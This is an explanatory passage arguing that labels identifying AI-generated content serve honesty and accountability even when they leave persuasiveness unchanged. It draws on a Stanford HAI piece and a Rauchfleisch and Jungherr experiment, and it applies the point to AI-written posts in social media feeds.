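Labels that identify an AI can be worthwhile even if they don't change how persuasive it is. People may want to know whether they are talking to a person or a machine before they reveal something private, and letting them believe the wrong thing is dishonest whether or not it affects their opinions. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) acknowledges that labels may improve transparency but calls for other safeguards alongside them, such as media literacy education.

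Labels could also help hold organisations responsible. If campaigns have to say that they use AI, journalists and regulators know which ones to ask about the AI's instructions. The label alone is unlikely to prompt the public to ask. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label did not make people more critical of the campaign, whereas the intent warning did.

Their experiment is also weak evidence about social media feeds. Nearly everyone who talked with the chatbot knew it was an AI, but someone scrolling past hundreds of AI-written posts in favour of a policy may assume that hundreds of people wrote them. A label on each post could keep them from overestimating the policy's support, even if the arguments remained just as persuasive.
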